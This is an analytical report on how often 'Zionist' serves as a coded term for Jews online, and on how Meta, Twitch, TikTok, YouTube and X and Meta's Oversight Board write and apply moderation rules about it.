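“Kikes” is universally accepted as a slur, but it scores much lower than “ZioNazi” because many people who tweet it are objecting to someone else's use of it. One popular tweet in the sample quoted the white supremacist Richard Spencer to denounce him. “Kikes” is old and notorious, so it attracts far more of this kind of comment than “ZioNazi” does. Some tweets use the same letters as a name. Jikeli and colleagues found in 2019 that news about the Spanish footballer Enrique García Martínez, known as Kike, caused peaks in their count of tweets containing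 that word.

The 34% figure also depends partly on two bots posing as an Australian businessman, which sent 35 of the antisemitic tweets. Without those tweets, the share would be about a quarter.

The antisemitic share of tweets containing a keyword is the precision of a filter that deletes all of them. Calculating the filter's recall, the share of all antisemitic tweets that it catches, would require knowing how many antisemitic tweets don't contain the keyword, but the Indiana team only looked at tweets containing one of its four keywords. A tweet claiming that Zionists have run Europe's banks since the Middle Ages could be in the dataset only if it also contained “Jews”, “Israel” or one of the slurs.

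The 467 antisemitic “ZioNazi” tweets make up 37% of the 1,250 antisemitic tweets in the dataset, but that figure doesn't estimate the keyword's recall on Twitter, because it depends on how many tweets the team chose to label for each keyword. Labelling twice as many “Jews” tweets would have lowered it. For the same reason, the overall antisemitic share of 18% does not estimate how much of Twitter, or even of Twitter's conversation about Jews, is antisemitic.

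Estimating recall properly would require a random sample of all tweets, chosen without keywords. That would be very expensive. If one tweet in a thousand were antisemitic, annotators who read 7,000 of them would find about seven.

Even so, a “ZioNazi” filter would miss many antisemitic tweets. According to Jikeli and colleagues, the two slurs appear in a few tens of thousands of tweets a year, while “Jews” and “Israel” appear in millions. If 11 per cent of just one million of those tweets were antisemitic, that would be 110,000 tweets, several times the number that contain the slurs.

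### The missing keyword

None of the 18 samples in the 2023 paper came from a search for plain “Zionist”, so the dataset can't be used to estimate what share of tweets containing the word are antisemitic. The figure for “ZioNazi” can't be used instead, because hardly anyone uses that word neutrally.

One indirect clue is that, in an earlier release of the dataset, “Zionist” was among the 25 most common words in the antisemitic tweets about “Jews”, but not in the tweets that the annotators considered acceptable. This does not mean that a tweet containing “Zionist” is probably antisemitic, because the acceptable tweets outnumbered the antisemitic ones by about eight to one. If the word appeared in 10% of the antisemitic tweets and 2% of the acceptable ones, most of the tweets containing it would be acceptable.

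### How the definition changes the labels

“ZioNazi” expresses in one word a comparison between Israeli policy and that of the Nazis, which the IHRA definition lists as an example of antisemitism. In the earlier release, when both annotators of an antisemitic “ZioNazi” tweet chose the same part of the definition, they chose that example 93% of the time. One annotator applied the example to every tweet that used the word approvingly.

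The 88% figure is therefore close to the share of tweets that use “ZioNazi” rather than object to it. It doesn't show how many of the writers meant Jews in general. Phrases about ethnic cleansing and land seizure recurred in these tweets, which suggests that many were at least partly about Israel. Annotators following the Jerusalem Declaration would have needed a reason beyond the use of “ZioNazi” to label each tweet antisemitic. They would have found one in some tweets, but the share labeled antisemitic would very likely have been lower.

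The figure for “Israel” also depends on the definition. When the annotators agreed on which part of the definition applied to an antisemitic tweet about Israel, they chose the example about denying Jews self-determination 68% of the time. If that proportion held for all the antisemitic tweets about Israel, excluding the ones that fit this example would lower the antisemitic share from 13% to about 4%. That is the extreme case, because the Jerusalem Declaration also treats it as antisemitic to deny Jews in Israel the right to exist and flourish there as Jews.

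Changing the definition would affect the “Jews” samples much less. In those samples, annotators most often chose the part about stereotypes and Jewish power (62%), on which the two definitions agree. Only 15% of their shared choices concerned self-determination. So the figures depend most on the definition for the keywords closest to the argument about “Zionist”.

### Counting “Zionist” directly

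*Platformed antisemitism on Twitter* (2022), an American study by Martin Riedl, Katie Joseff, Stu Soorholtz and Samuel Woolley, did count the word itself. It sorted 99,062 tweets from around the 2018 US midterm elections into categories and counted them. Just under half of the uses of “Zionist” were in an antisemitic context. The hashtag #zionists had the third-highest rate of antisemitic content, behind #soros and #votered. Antisemitic uses were common in tweets related to QAnon, the conspiracy theory about a secret ring of child abusers in the American elite.

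The tweets were about an American election, at a time when conspiracy theorists were focused on the financier George Soros. A sample of tweets about Israel would include more from diplomats, journalists and campaigners who use the word in its ordinary sense. The figure of one half is good evidence that coded use was not confined to neo-Nazi websites by 2018, but it is a poor estimate of how often the word is used that way on Twitter in general.

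The study closest to the question is *Who Are the ‘Zionists’?* (Marincea, 2025), which started with 8,061 Romanian-language messages containing the word, published between March 2023 and March 2024. Marincea labelled random samples totalling about 800 messages, or 10%. She wrote her labelling guideline to separate antisemitic references to Israel and Zionism from other references, drawing on the IHRA definition, the Jerusalem Declaration and the Nexus Document, an American text about when criticism of Israel becomes antisemitic.

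Up to 85% of the comments used “Zionist” in an antisemitic context, compared with 60% of the posts and tweets and 14.9% of the web articles. A filter that deleted every message containing the word would wrongly delete about 15 of every 100 comments it removed and 85 of every 100 articles. A single figure for the whole internet would hide this difference. The difference also suggests that a platform could reasonably treat the word as a stronger warning sign in a comment thread than in a link to a news story.

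Marincea concludes that political criticism of Israel should not be conflated with antisemitism, and that online commenters overwhelmingly use “Zionist” as a stand-in for “Jew” and attach classical stereotypes to it. This second conclusion carries more weight because two of her three starting points protect more criticism of Israel than the IHRA definition does. Some of the messages she did not consider antisemitic contained other racial prejudice, most often against Palestinians.

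The Romanian figures may not hold for English. Romania has its own tradition of antisemitic politics, going back to the Iron Guard, a fascist movement of the 1930s. Even with the same definition, the share of posts labelled antisemitic varies between languages. Annotators applied the IHRA definition to more than 8,000 German-language tweets from 2019–2022, found by searching for “Juden” (“Jews”) and “Israel”, and labelled only about 4% antisemitic.

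A second Romanian dataset shows how much the list of keywords matters. In *AntiSemRO*, Dinu, Moldovan and Marincea (2025) collected 2,165 posts from popular Facebook groups. Their keywords included “Zionist” and “Zionism”, but also words for Jews, “Holocaust”, “pogrom” and the name of the Iron Guard's leader, Corneliu Zelea Codreanu. Two researchers labelled the posts, with a kappa of 0.67, and placed only 218, or 10%, in the negative category. Another 786 had nothing to do with the subject, including one about a stray dog found near a street named after the deportation of the Jews.

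The available labels also matter. *AntiSemRO* puts pro-Israel activism under “positive” and has no separate label for harsh but non-antisemitic criticism of Zionism, so annotators have to put such posts under another label. Dinu and colleagues include among their examples of “generic antisemitism” a post about the annual Jerusalem Day march, which mentions that some marchers chanted racist slogans. They count it as a tendentious presentation of Jews. The passage they print reads much like a news report, and other annotators might well have called it neutral.

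Measuring hostility automatically would not avoid these choices. When Dinu and colleagues scored the emotional tone of the posts they studied, the most negative scores were in the “Zionism” category, which contained pro-Israel activism, rather than in “Antisemitism”. “Zionism” also had the most positive scores. A post's tone indicates how strongly its writer feels, not whom the post is about.

### Since October 2023

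The Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023 and the war in Gaza brought the word “Zionist” into many more conversations. This could have raised or lowered the antisemitic share, since a war produces more abuse of Jews and also more political argument. In the Indiana “Jews” samples, the share rose from 6% in the first four months of 2021 to 19.6% from May to August, which included that May's fighting between Israel and Hamas, then fell to 5.6% in the rest of the year. A percentage from a quiet period may therefore not hold during a war. The “Israel” samples end in April 2021, before the fighting.

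Marincea's sample covers the seven months before the attack and more than five months after it, ending in March 2024. Her headline percentages combine the two periods, so they don't measure the change.

*Antisemitism on X* (2025), from Indiana's Institute for the Study of Contemporary Antisemitism, covers September 2023 to May 2024 but has only 292 tweets, all containing “Jews”. They are “top” tweets, which the site selects for prominence, rather than a random sample. The same institute's *The Image of Israel on X and TikTok After 10/7* (2024) compares samples from before and after the attack and describes a rise in antisemitism and in negative sentiment towards Israel and Jews. That rise doesn't establish whether a larger share of uses of “Zionist” were coded, because political uses could have grown faster than coded ones.

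*Online Antisemitic Narratives*, a project covering Hungary, Italy, Poland and Romania, had a better design for measuring change. It compared the first fifteen days of April 2023 with the same days in 2024, reviewing nearly 7,000 articles, comments and Facebook posts per country under the IHRA definition of antisemitism. The project studied antisemitic narratives in general. Applying the same method to a random sample of English posts containing “Zionist”, and labelling whom each writer meant, would give platforms the estimate they need of how often the word is used to mean “Jew”.

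## Which attacks on “Zionists” do Meta and other platforms prohibit?

Meta, which has the most detailed rule on “Zionist”, lets users insult Zionists but prohibits certain kinds of attack that it associates with hatred of Jews. Twitch and TikTok have shorter rules based on the same idea, while YouTube and X seem to rely on their general bans on hate speech. The platforms with rules on “Zionist” wrote them without a reliable public estimate of how often English-speaking users mean “Jew” by it.

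### How Meta arrived at its rule

In August 2020, more than 120 organisations wrote to the board of Facebook (now Meta), urging it to adopt the IHRA definition in full. Facebook replied that its policies already drew on the definition, but didn't adopt it as its rule. That month it banned one stereotype that the definition mentions, the claim that Jewish people control the world or its main institutions. The ban named only Jews, so a moderator who saw the same claim about “Zionists” still had to work out whom the writer meant. The American Jewish Committee, an advocacy organisation, started pressing platforms about the word “Zionist” around this time. The Forward's *Antisemitism is constantly evolving*, an opinion piece that welcomed Meta's rule in July 2024, dates the committee's first discussion with Meta to almost four years earlier.

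The Intercept (2021) obtained previously undisclosed instructions from Facebook's internal rulebook, apparently in use since 2019, on when moderators should treat “Zionist” as a proxy for “Jew” or “Israeli”. If a post explicitly mentioned Jews or Israelis, and a comment below it attacked “Zionists” without any other context, moderators had to assume that the commenter meant Jews or Israelis and delete the comment. Moderators also had to read “Zionists” as “Jews” in comparisons with rats.

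It illustrated the instruction about comments with two examples. Moderators had to delete a comment cursing Zionists under a post reading “Israeli settlers refuse to leave houses built on Palestinian territory”. Under “Zionist movement turns 60”, a comment saying that Zionists were awful and that the writer hated them all was allowed. Without the word “Israeli” in the post about settlers, moderators would have had no reason under this instruction to delete the curse. The settler example was a strange choice, because someone who reads about settlers and then curses Zionists is probably angry about the settlements and using the word in its political sense.

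In 2020 Facebook asked Marwa Fatafta of Access Now, a digital-rights group, for feedback on treating “Zionist” as a proxy, as though the policy were only a proposal. In March 2021 Facebook's human rights chief, Miranda Sissons, told a conference of Palestinian activists that the company had made “no decision” on the matter. After The Intercept obtained the rulebook, a Facebook spokeswoman said that the company allowed critical discussion of Zionists but removed attacks when context suggested that the word stood for Jews or Israelis.

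Meta reopened the question during the war in Gaza. In February, *Meta allegedly reviews hate speech policy on 'Zionist' term* (Bhuiyan and Paul, 2024) reported that Meta had met more than ten Arab, Muslim and pro-Palestinian organisations to discuss the review. In March the subject went to Meta's Policy Forum, which considers rule changes. Meta consulted 145 stakeholders, including academics, civil-rights groups and free-speech organisations. One was Jewish Voice for Peace, an anti-Zionist Jewish organisation, according to Novara Media's *Meta Extends Ban on the Term ‘Zionist’* (2024). CyberWell, which monitors antisemitism online, sent Meta an analysis of posts that used “Zionist” in place of “Jew” and often escaped detection, according to Jewish Insider's *Meta updates hate speech policy on term ‘Zionist’*. Meta said it hadn't started the review at any outside group's request. That may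 be true of the proposal itself, but by then several groups had been asking for a change for years.

Meta announced its decision on 9 July 2024 in *Update from the Policy Forum on our approach to ‘Zionist’* (2024). It conceded that there was “nothing approaching a global consensus” on what people mean by the word. Many of those consulted understood it as a proxy for Jews or Israelis, especially when it appeared alongside old stories about Jewish power. Many others took it to mean followers of an ideology, or the Israeli government and its supporters. Meta had also studied how people used the word on its own platforms, but the announcement gives no figures from that research, which might have supplied the estimate that outside researchers lack.

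### The old rule and what Meta added

Before July 2024, Meta treated “Zionist” as a proxy for Jews or Israelis in two cases:

- when a post compared Zionists to rats, as Nazi propaganda had compared Jews;
- when the context made clear that “Zionist” meant “Jew” or “Israeli”.

Meta's example of a clear context is “Today the Jews celebrate Passover. I hate those Zionists.” “Those” refers to the Jews in the first sentence, so there is hardly any doubt about the target. The guidance reported in 2021 required much less, since a moderator could infer the meaning from someone else's post. Access Now's *It's not a glitch* described the old rule as covering only dehumanising or violent uses of the word. Meta's example is neither, so the rule was somewhat broader.

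Meta kept both cases and added another. It would now also remove attacks on “Zionists” that are “not explicitly about the political movement” and instead use antisemitic stereotypes, or that threaten Jews or Israelis with intimidation, violence or other harm “under the guise of attacking Zionists”. The announcement listed five kinds of attack:

- claims that Zionists run the world or control the media;
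- dehumanising comparisons, for example to pigs, vermin or filth;
- calls for physical harm;
- “denials of existence”;
- mockery of Zionists for having a disease.

Meta introduced the list with “including”, so its moderators can presumably remove other antisemitic stereotypes too. Comparisons with criminals are not on the list. Meta did not decide whether to prohibit them and asked for guidance from its Oversight Board, an independent panel that reviews its moderation decisions.

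The July 2024 rule changed the evidence moderators need. Before, they needed something besides the attack to show whom the writer meant, such as the mention of Passover, unless the attack was a comparison with rats. Now a longer list of attacks is enough by itself, on the grounds that in these cases “Zionist” “often appears to be a proxy”. “Often” leaves room for exceptions, but moderators don't have to look for them unless the post is explicitly political, so they will remove some posts whose writers did mean supporters of Zionism.

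How often "Zionist" means something other than "Jew" probably depends on the kind of attack. It probably rarely does in claims that Zionists control the world's media, because people have long said the same of Jews. Calling Zionists pigs is weaker evidence that the writer means Jews. Medieval German churches displayed carvings of Jews with a sow, but people also call policemen, landlords and politicians pigs. Readers can't tell from a call to beat up Zionists, or a joke about a Zionist with influenza, whether the writer means Jews. Meta may have better reasons to remove such posts than the likelihood that they're about Jews.

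Meta protects people by both religion and nationality, so it isn't convincing to object, as Novara Media did, that a rule covering “Jew” and “Israeli” together appears to conflate the two. But covering both makes the rule harder to apply. In a post about the war, it is much easier to find evidence that “Zionists” means Israelis than that it means Jews, and people commonly use a nationality to refer to a country's government or army.

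### Six posts, step by step

The steps below are a reconstruction, because Meta hasn't published a flow chart for the word. They are based on the July 2024 announcement and Meta's *Hateful Conduct* standard, the public text of the policy that includes the rule.

1. Does the post attack people? Criticism of Zionism as an idea can normally stay up. So can a post that clearly repeats someone else's attack to report or condemn it.
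2. Does the post compare Zionists to rats, or does the context make clear that they are Jews or Israelis? If so, the moderator treats “Zionists” as “Jews” or “Israelis” and applies the whole standard.
3. Is the post explicitly about the political movement? If so, it stays up.
4. Does the post use an antisemitic stereotype or one of the other listed attacks? If so, it comes down. Otherwise it stays up.

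Serious threats fall under a separate policy on violence and incitement, so they are prohibited even if the user shows that by "Zionists" he means a political movement.

The posts in this table are invented.

| Post | Deciding step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| “Members of the Zionist movement are fools.” | Step 3: the post names the movement. | Stays up |
| “Zionists are fools.” | Step 4: an ordinary insult isn't on the list. | Stays up |
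| “The synagogue car park is full again. Zionists are fools.” | Step 2: the synagogue shows that the writer means Jews. | Comes down |
| “Zionists choose what goes on the evening news.” | Step 4: this is a claim about media control. | Comes down |
| “Members of the Zionist movement choose what goes on the evening news.” | Step 3 or step 4 | Unclear |
| “I hope there are no Zionists left by 2050.” | Step 4, depending on what the writer hopes will happen to them | Unclear |

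Meta allows “Zionists are fools” for the same reason it allows “Supporters of ‘X political movement’ are stupid”, an example from its explanation of the policy. The post about the car park contains the same insult, but Meta removes it because a moderator reads it as “Jews are fools”, and the standard bans calling a religious group stupid. If the writer had shown the synagogue in a photograph instead of mentioning it in the text, a moderator or classifier that saw only the text would have let the post through. Meta admits that its reviewers and software often have limited context.

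Before the rule changed in July 2024, the fourth post would probably have stayed up, because nothing outside the claim itself indicates that the writer means Jews.

### “Explicitly about the political movement”

The fifth post differs from the fourth only in naming the Zionist movement. Meta's rule could be read to allow the fifth post because it is explicitly about the movement. But that reading would let anyone spread the old myth that Jews control the media by adding three or four words.

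On the other reading, a post that uses one of the listed attacks isn't really about the movement, even if the user says it is. This prevents the evasion but leaves the exception with no effect, because posts without a listed attack or a stereotype stay up anyway.

The sensible reading must lie somewhere in between. “At the congress of 1903 the Zionists fought like pigs over a trough” compares people to pigs, but the target is plainly a group of delegates at a political meeting. The exception could reasonably cover that post. It shouldn't cover a claim that makes no more sense about the movement than about “Zionists” in general. A moderator would have to ask whether the details fit a political movement, not just whether the writer mentions one, but the announcement doesn't include that instruction.

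It is also unclear whether the exception covers the Israeli government and army. Meta's consultation found that many people use “Zionists” mainly for that government and its supporters, but the exception refers only to “the political movement”. Suppose someone writes, “The Zionists shelled our street again, the pigs.” The writer obviously means soldiers. Taken literally, the July 2024 rule prohibits the post, because it compares Zionists to pigs and isn't about a movement. The general standard may still allow it, because its strictest section doesn't protect groups that a post describes as having carried out violent crimes, or groups that make up less than half of a protected group. That depends on whether the moderator regards the shelling as a crime and the soldiers as a distinct group, and both are hard to judge from such a short post.

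### “Denials of existence”

Until January 2025, Meta's general standard explained this phrase with sentence patterns. Users could not write that a protected group doesn't exist, that there is “no such thing” as the group, or that it shouldn't exist. These patterns work reasonably well for an ethnic group. Its members can't leave it by changing their minds, so writing that the group shouldn't exist means wishing them gone.

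“I hope there are no Zionists left by 2050” might express a wish for mass death, or a wish that every Zionist be persuaded to give up Zionism. People who say they look forward to a world without racists or communists usually mean the second. It's unclear from the post which is meant, though “left” makes it sound a little worse. If the post continued “so let's keep arguing with them”, it would be ordinary political speech.

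The “no such thing” pattern has a similar problem. “There's no such thing as a liberal Zionist” is a familiar claim in arguments about Israel. People who make it think liberalism and Zionism contradict each other, and they aren't denying that anyone exists. A system that looked for the pattern could easily remove the sentence, even though a reviewer who understood the argument would leave it alone.

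The rule against “denials of existence” covers attacks on “Zionists”, so it doesn't cover “Israel should not exist”, which is about a state. Meta generally allows attacks on institutions and concepts unless they're likely to contribute to imminent harm or discrimination against the people associated with them. Many people who apply the IHRA definition, which the 2020 letter asked Meta to adopt, would count “Israel should not exist” as antisemitic, so Meta's rule is narrower here too.

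### The rewrite of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta rewrote its hate-speech policy and renamed it “hateful conduct”. Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, a record for the monitoring project Open Terms Archive, found that the change significantly broadened what users could post. Neither the old nor the new version of the public standard contains the word “Zionist”. Both have a general sentence under which Meta sometimes treats words as “frequently used proxies” for protected characteristics, and the rule on “Zionist” has to rest on that sentence.

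Meta says it treats a proxy as if the writer had named the protected group. If so, an attack on “Zionists” should break the rules only if the same attack on Jews or Israelis would. The table compares the five kinds of attack from July 2024 with the current general standard.

| Attack listed in July 2024 | What the current standard bans |
|---|---|
| Running the world or controlling the media | Claims that Jewish people control financial, political or media institutions |
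| Dehumanising comparisons | Comparisons to animals, insects, microbes or subhuman beings; “filth” no longer appears, but “dirtiness” is among the less severe insults |
| Calls for physical harm | Hopes for death, disease or accidents, with serious threats under a separate policy |
| Denials of existence | No matching entry |
| Mocking for a disease | Mocking people for having or experiencing a disease |

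Most of the rule therefore still has a basis in the general standard, but the ban on denials of existence does not. A moderator might remove “Jews shouldn't exist” as a hope for their death, but can no longer cite the patterns that used to cover it. It would be odd for Meta to still protect “Zionists” from a kind of sentence that it no longer lists as an attack on Jews. Either that part of the July 2024 rule has lapsed, or moderators still enforce it under internal guidance.

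The rewrite also removed “I hate” and “I can't stand” from Meta's list of things users cannot write about a protected group. The only contemptuous expressions still listed are those suggesting that the target causes sickness. In the introduction to the standard, Meta still promises to remove “expressions of contempt or disgust”, so it isn't certain that “I hate Jews” is now allowed. But the Passover post, which Meta offered as the obvious case of a proxy, might now stay up even if the moderator correctly concluded that “Zionists” meant Jews.

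The best public evidence that Meta still applies its rule comes from Jordana Cutler, its public policy director for Israel and the Jewish diaspora. In a report online by January 2026, the Jerusalem Post quoted her as telling its Miami conference that Meta removes “hate speech against Zionists when antisemitic tropes are invoked”. She also mentioned threats of violence and claims that Jews control institutions, two parts of the rule with a clear basis in the current standard. The report doesn't mention denials of existence, but in a short speech she could easily have left out a category that moderators still use.

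### Twitch

Twitch, a livestreaming service owned by Amazon, announced its position on the word “Zionist” on 15 November 2024. JTA (2024) reported that a member of Congress had recently written to Twitch's executives alleging that the platform “emboldens” antisemitism. Jewish Insider's *Twitch updates terms of service to ban use of Zionist* (2024) quotes the announcement as allowing references to the political movement “whether in a supportive or critical way”, although several headlines said that Twitch had banned the word.

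Twitch's *Community Guidelines* put the rule in an “enforcement note”, which the company says clarifies an existing policy. Twitch treats “Zionists” as a proxy for Jews or Israelis when a user promotes harm or violence, makes a dehumanising comparison or perpetuates an antisemitic stereotype. This approach is similar to Meta's in using the kind of attack as evidence of the target. The note doesn't mention denials of existence or mockery of the sick. Twitch's general policy does prohibit statements that a protected group shouldn't exist, but a moderator would first need a reason to treat “Zionists” as such a group.

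The note is clearer about violence than Meta's announcement. Twitch forbids comments that call for violence against Zionism “as a political movement”, so a user can't defend such a comment by explaining that he meant the politics. Twitch allows criticism of the movement and prohibits dehumanising comparisons but, like Meta, doesn't explain how it treats a post that criticises the movement using stereotypes or animal comparisons.

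Twitch gives one example of a comment it allows, “Zionist settlers keep encroaching Palestinian borders,” and one of a comment it prohibits, “Zionist” followed by the name of an animal. The allowed example is so mild that no platform would be likely to remove it under a hate-speech rule. Facebook's 2019 examples were flawed, but they dealt with someone swearing about settlers, which is the sort of comment moderators have to judge. A viewer who types “Zionist settlers are fools” into a Twitch chat can probably infer from the note that the comment is allowed, because the note doesn't list ordinary insults among the uses that make the word a proxy.

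Twitch prohibits “Zionist pig” without requiring any sign that the target is Jewish or Israeli, even though the phrase could be aimed at a politician for his views. This makes moderation more consistent, which matters in a live chat where comments pass in seconds. But it also means that Twitch describes some political abuse as hatred of a protected group, when it could have simply forbidden the abuse.

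### TikTok

TikTok adopted its rule a few months before Meta expanded its own. In October 2024, TikTok updated a running statement on the war that it had first published a week after the Hamas attack (TikTok, 2023). It said it had begun early in 2024 to recognise “Zionist” as a proxy for a protected attribute when a user means Jewish or Israeli identity and not a political ideology. It also said it had seen more hateful uses of the word.

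TikTok's statement doesn't list attacks or give examples. As worded, it requires moderators to decide whom the user means before considering what the user says about them. This is closer to Meta's old test of context than to Meta's list of attacks. “Zionists are fools” would stay up if the user meant the ideology, and so would “Zionists are pigs”, unless another rule covered it. TikTok's approach is fairer to individual writers than a fixed list, but harder to apply to short comments, many of which give no clue about whom the writer means. TikTok says automated systems carry out 80% of its removals, so software presumably makes many of these judgements.

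Adam Presser, who became chief executive of TikTok's new American company in January 2026, described the rule differently at a World Jewish Congress event in 2025. He said that people could call themselves proud Zionists, but that “calling somebody a Zionist as a dirty name” counted as hate speech (quoted in Lorenz, 2026, *The Disastrous Rollout of the Trump-Approved TikTok Serves as a Stark Warning*).

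Taken literally, Presser's version prohibits much more than the written rule. Someone who tells a senator “You're nothing but a Zionist” after a vote on arms is using the word as a dirty name, but the written rule would allow the remark because it refers to the senator's politics. Presser's version would remove it. His version would also protect supporters of Zionism but not their opponents, since users could still scornfully call someone an “anti-Zionist”. Presser was summarising the policy for an audience, and the written statement is the better guide to it, but moderators trained on his summary would remove a lot of political insults. Lorenz points out that the rule predates Presser's appointment, which many users who shared the clip after the change of ownership may not have realised.

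### YouTube and X

YouTube's *Hate speech policy* prohibits content that promotes violence or hatred against people because of attributes that include religion, nationality and ethnicity. It does not list Zionists as a protected group. A video claiming that Zionists secretly run the world's banks could still break the policy if a reviewer concluded that the speaker meant Jews, but YouTube doesn't appear to have said publicly what evidence a reviewer would need to conclude that.

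X also protects people by religion, ethnicity and national origin, but doesn't appear to have announced a rule on “Zionist”. In November 2023 its owner, Elon Musk, wrote that “decolonization” and “from the river to the sea” necessarily imply genocide, and that clear calls for extreme violence would lead to suspension. Neither phrase names a group of people, so moderators can't use his post to decide whether an attack on “Zionists” is an attack on Jews.

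## May users write that “Zionists are war criminals”?

Meta banned five kinds of attack on “Zionists” in July 2024, and comparing them with criminals was not one of the five. Its hate-speech policy at the time forbade comparing any protected group with criminals, so a moderator who read “Zionists are war criminals” as “Israelis are war criminals” would have had to remove it. But people often use a nationality as shorthand for a government or an army. Someone who writes that the Americans bombed a city means the US air force, and Meta considers such speech “generally political rather than hateful”.

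Deciding that “Zionists” means “Israelis” is therefore not enough to justify removal. If “Israelis” means the Israeli army, the post accuses an army of war crimes, which is ordinary political speech. The same argument doesn't work if “Zionists” means Jews, because Jews as a group have no army. Calling Jews war criminals over Israel's conduct holds them collectively responsible for it, which is antisemitic under both the IHRA definition and the Jerusalem Declaration.

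Meta left the question open and looked to its Oversight Board for guidance. The Board takes cases from Meta and from users who appeal. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on particular posts. It can reject the Board's policy recommendations but has to respond to them within 60 days. Meta chose three posts for the Board to consider, none of which contained the word “Zionist”.

### Russians, Americans, Israelis and Indians

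The Oversight Board's *Criminal Allegations Based on Nationality* (25 September 2024) ruled on all three posts together, overturning one of Meta's removals and upholding the other two.

The Board restored an Arabic Facebook post from December 2023 that called both Russians and Americans criminals. The writer thought Americans “more honorable” because they admit their crimes, whereas Russians want to benefit from them. A classifier had flagged the post for human review, but Meta's system closed the report before anyone looked at it. The post stayed up for three months, until Meta's policy staff picked it as a test case, decided it broke the rules and took it down.

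The Board upheld the removal of a Threads reply from January 2024 that said “Genocide … all Israelis are criminals.” The user was answering another user's comment, “genocide of terror tunnels?”, under a video about the war in Gaza. The Board also upheld the removal of an Instagram comment from March 2024 in which a user writing “as a Pakistani” called all Indians rapists, under a video of a woman surrounded by men who seemed to be looking at her.

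Meta defended all three removals for the same reason. Its internal guidelines allowed “qualified” statements about a group's behaviour but not “unqualified” ones, which attributed the behaviour to all or most of the group. A user could qualify an accusation by tying it to a particular crime or conflict, but none of these users had. In an earlier case, Meta had told the Board that reviewers were to remove a statement about a group's behaviour by default if the user hadn't made clear whether it was qualified or unqualified.

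The Board thought the Arabic post was most plausibly about two states. Comparing Russia with the United States makes sense as a comment on world politics, and linguists the Board consulted said the Arabic words could express resentment of the two countries' policies. Other experts reported that people on social media use “criminals” more often for Russia's leaders and soldiers than for ordinary Russians.

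For the other two posts, the majority relied mainly on the word “all”. “All Indians” plainly refers to people, and the men in the video had no apparent connection to India's government. The Threads reply was harder because it appeared under a video about a war and began by naming a crime that states are often accused of. The majority still found nothing “unambiguously” indicating that the user meant the Israeli state. For the Arabic post, it had required only that a reading be the most plausible one. The difference is defensible if “all” creates a presumption that the writer means people, which the writer must then rebut, but the Board didn't state such a rule.

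### Was removal necessary?

A minority of the Board objected to removing the posts about Israelis and Indians. Under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the Board uses as a guide to Meta's responsibilities, a restriction on speech must be necessary and proportionate. The minority took this to mean that Meta should ask whether harm was likely and imminent, and should remove a post only if milder measures would not prevent the harm. Meta could have shown the posts to fewer people, stopped users from sharing them, attached a label or temporarily blocked the people who posted them. The minority thought that a company must show publicly that such measures would fail, and that Meta had not done so.

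The majority replied that hateful posts can cause harm cumulatively, even when no single post incites violence. It cited warnings of rising antisemitism and Islamophobia after 7 October 2023, including the Anti-Defamation League's report of a 361% increase in antisemitic incidents in the United States. It concluded that content like the Threads reply was likely to contribute to imminent offline harm.

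The 361% figure shows that Jews had reason to be afraid, but not that deleting the reply would protect them better than reducing its reach, which was the minority's point. The Board also had little evidence about how well the alternatives work. Meta told it that users who were warned that a post might break the rules deleted the post more than 20% of the time. That figure covers all kinds of violations over twelve weeks in 2023, so it may be a poor guide to angry replies about a war.

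The disagreement matters for “Zionists are war criminals” because a platform that is unsure whom a post attacks could limit its spread instead of removing it. If it limited a post by mistake, the writer would lose some readers and might never learn why.

### Signals that a post is about a state

Meta had offered the Board two ways to change the policy. One was an “escalation-only” rule, under which moderators would keep removing these posts unless a specialist team reviewed one and decided it was about a state. The specialists could consider the whole context, including whether the country was at war. But they see few posts, mostly ones that reach them through the press, partner organisations or Meta's own staff. Meta acknowledged that users without access to the team might find this unfair, and the Board rejected the idea as inadequate.

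The other was an exception that ordinary moderators could apply. Meta's *Criminal Allegations Based on Nationality* (2024), the company's own page on the case, describes it as exempting nationality, or certain subsets such as soldiers, from the ban on criminal comparisons. Meta gave the Board three versions:

- allow every criminal comparison based on nationality;
- allow those aimed at groups that probably stand for a government, such as “Russian soldiers”;
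- allow some types of criminal allegation and not others.

The Board thought the broadest version would protect too many attacks on ordinary people, so it combined the two narrower ones. It proposed that moderators look for signals in the post. The clearest is a reference to a state actor, such as the police, the army, soldiers, the government or other officials. In a photograph, a military uniform could also be a signal. Another is the type of crime. States and armed organisations typically commit atrocities and grave human rights violations, such as those listed in the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, while private individuals commit most other crimes.

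The Board also suggested looking at words such as “all” and “the”. “All” is a strong sign that the writer is generalising about people. The Board contradicted itself on “the”. In its summary, it grouped “the Americans commit crimes” with “all Americans commit crimes” as a possible generalisation about a whole people, but in the full decision it wrote that “the” may refer to a particular group or place. Meta had used “the Americans” as its example of shorthand for a government. Moderators could hardly apply the signal in English without knowing which reading to follow. Arabic normally uses the definite article in generalisations, though the Board did warn that these signals vary between languages.

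The Board recommended an exception to the ban on criminal comparisons for cases where the actors or the crimes “imply a reference to a state rather than targeting people based on nationality”. The draft joins actors and crimes with “and/or”, so either would be enough. Elsewhere in the decision, the Board set a stricter condition for crimes, protecting accusations of atrocities that come with references to state actions or policies.

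### Applying the signals to “Zionists”

The table shows how the exception might apply if a moderator has already concluded that “Zionists” means Israelis. The posts are invented.

| Post | Signals | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| “Zionist soldiers commit war crimes.” | A state actor and a crime typical of states | Stays up |
| “Zionists are war criminals.” | A crime typical of states | Probably stays up |
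| “All Zionists are criminals.” | “All”, with no particular crime or actor | Comes down |
| “All Zionists are war criminals.” | “All”, but also a crime typical of states | Unclear |

“Zionists are war criminals” would fit the draft exception because the Rome Statute includes war crimes. The stricter version would also require some reference to what Israel has done, which a news report shared by the user might provide.

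The last post is difficult because its signals conflict, much as they did in the Threads reply. Genocide is also in the Rome Statute, so a moderator could read the draft exception as protecting “Genocide … all Israelis are criminals”, which the Board told Meta in the same decision to keep off the platform. The Board evidently gave the word “all” more weight than the mention of a crime, but a moderator who had only the text of the exception wouldn't know that.

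All four results assume that “Zionists” means Israelis. For “Russians” or “Indians”, the moderator has to decide whether the writer means a people or its state. “Zionists” may also mean supporters of a movement or Jews, and the Board's signals weren't designed to detect either. The clearest example is the word “all”. “All Israelis” can hardly mean just the government, so “all” makes it more likely that the writer is attacking people for their nationality. But it doesn't show who the writer thinks Zionists are. “All Zionists” may mean everyone who supports Zionism, and Meta lets users insult the supporters of a political movement.

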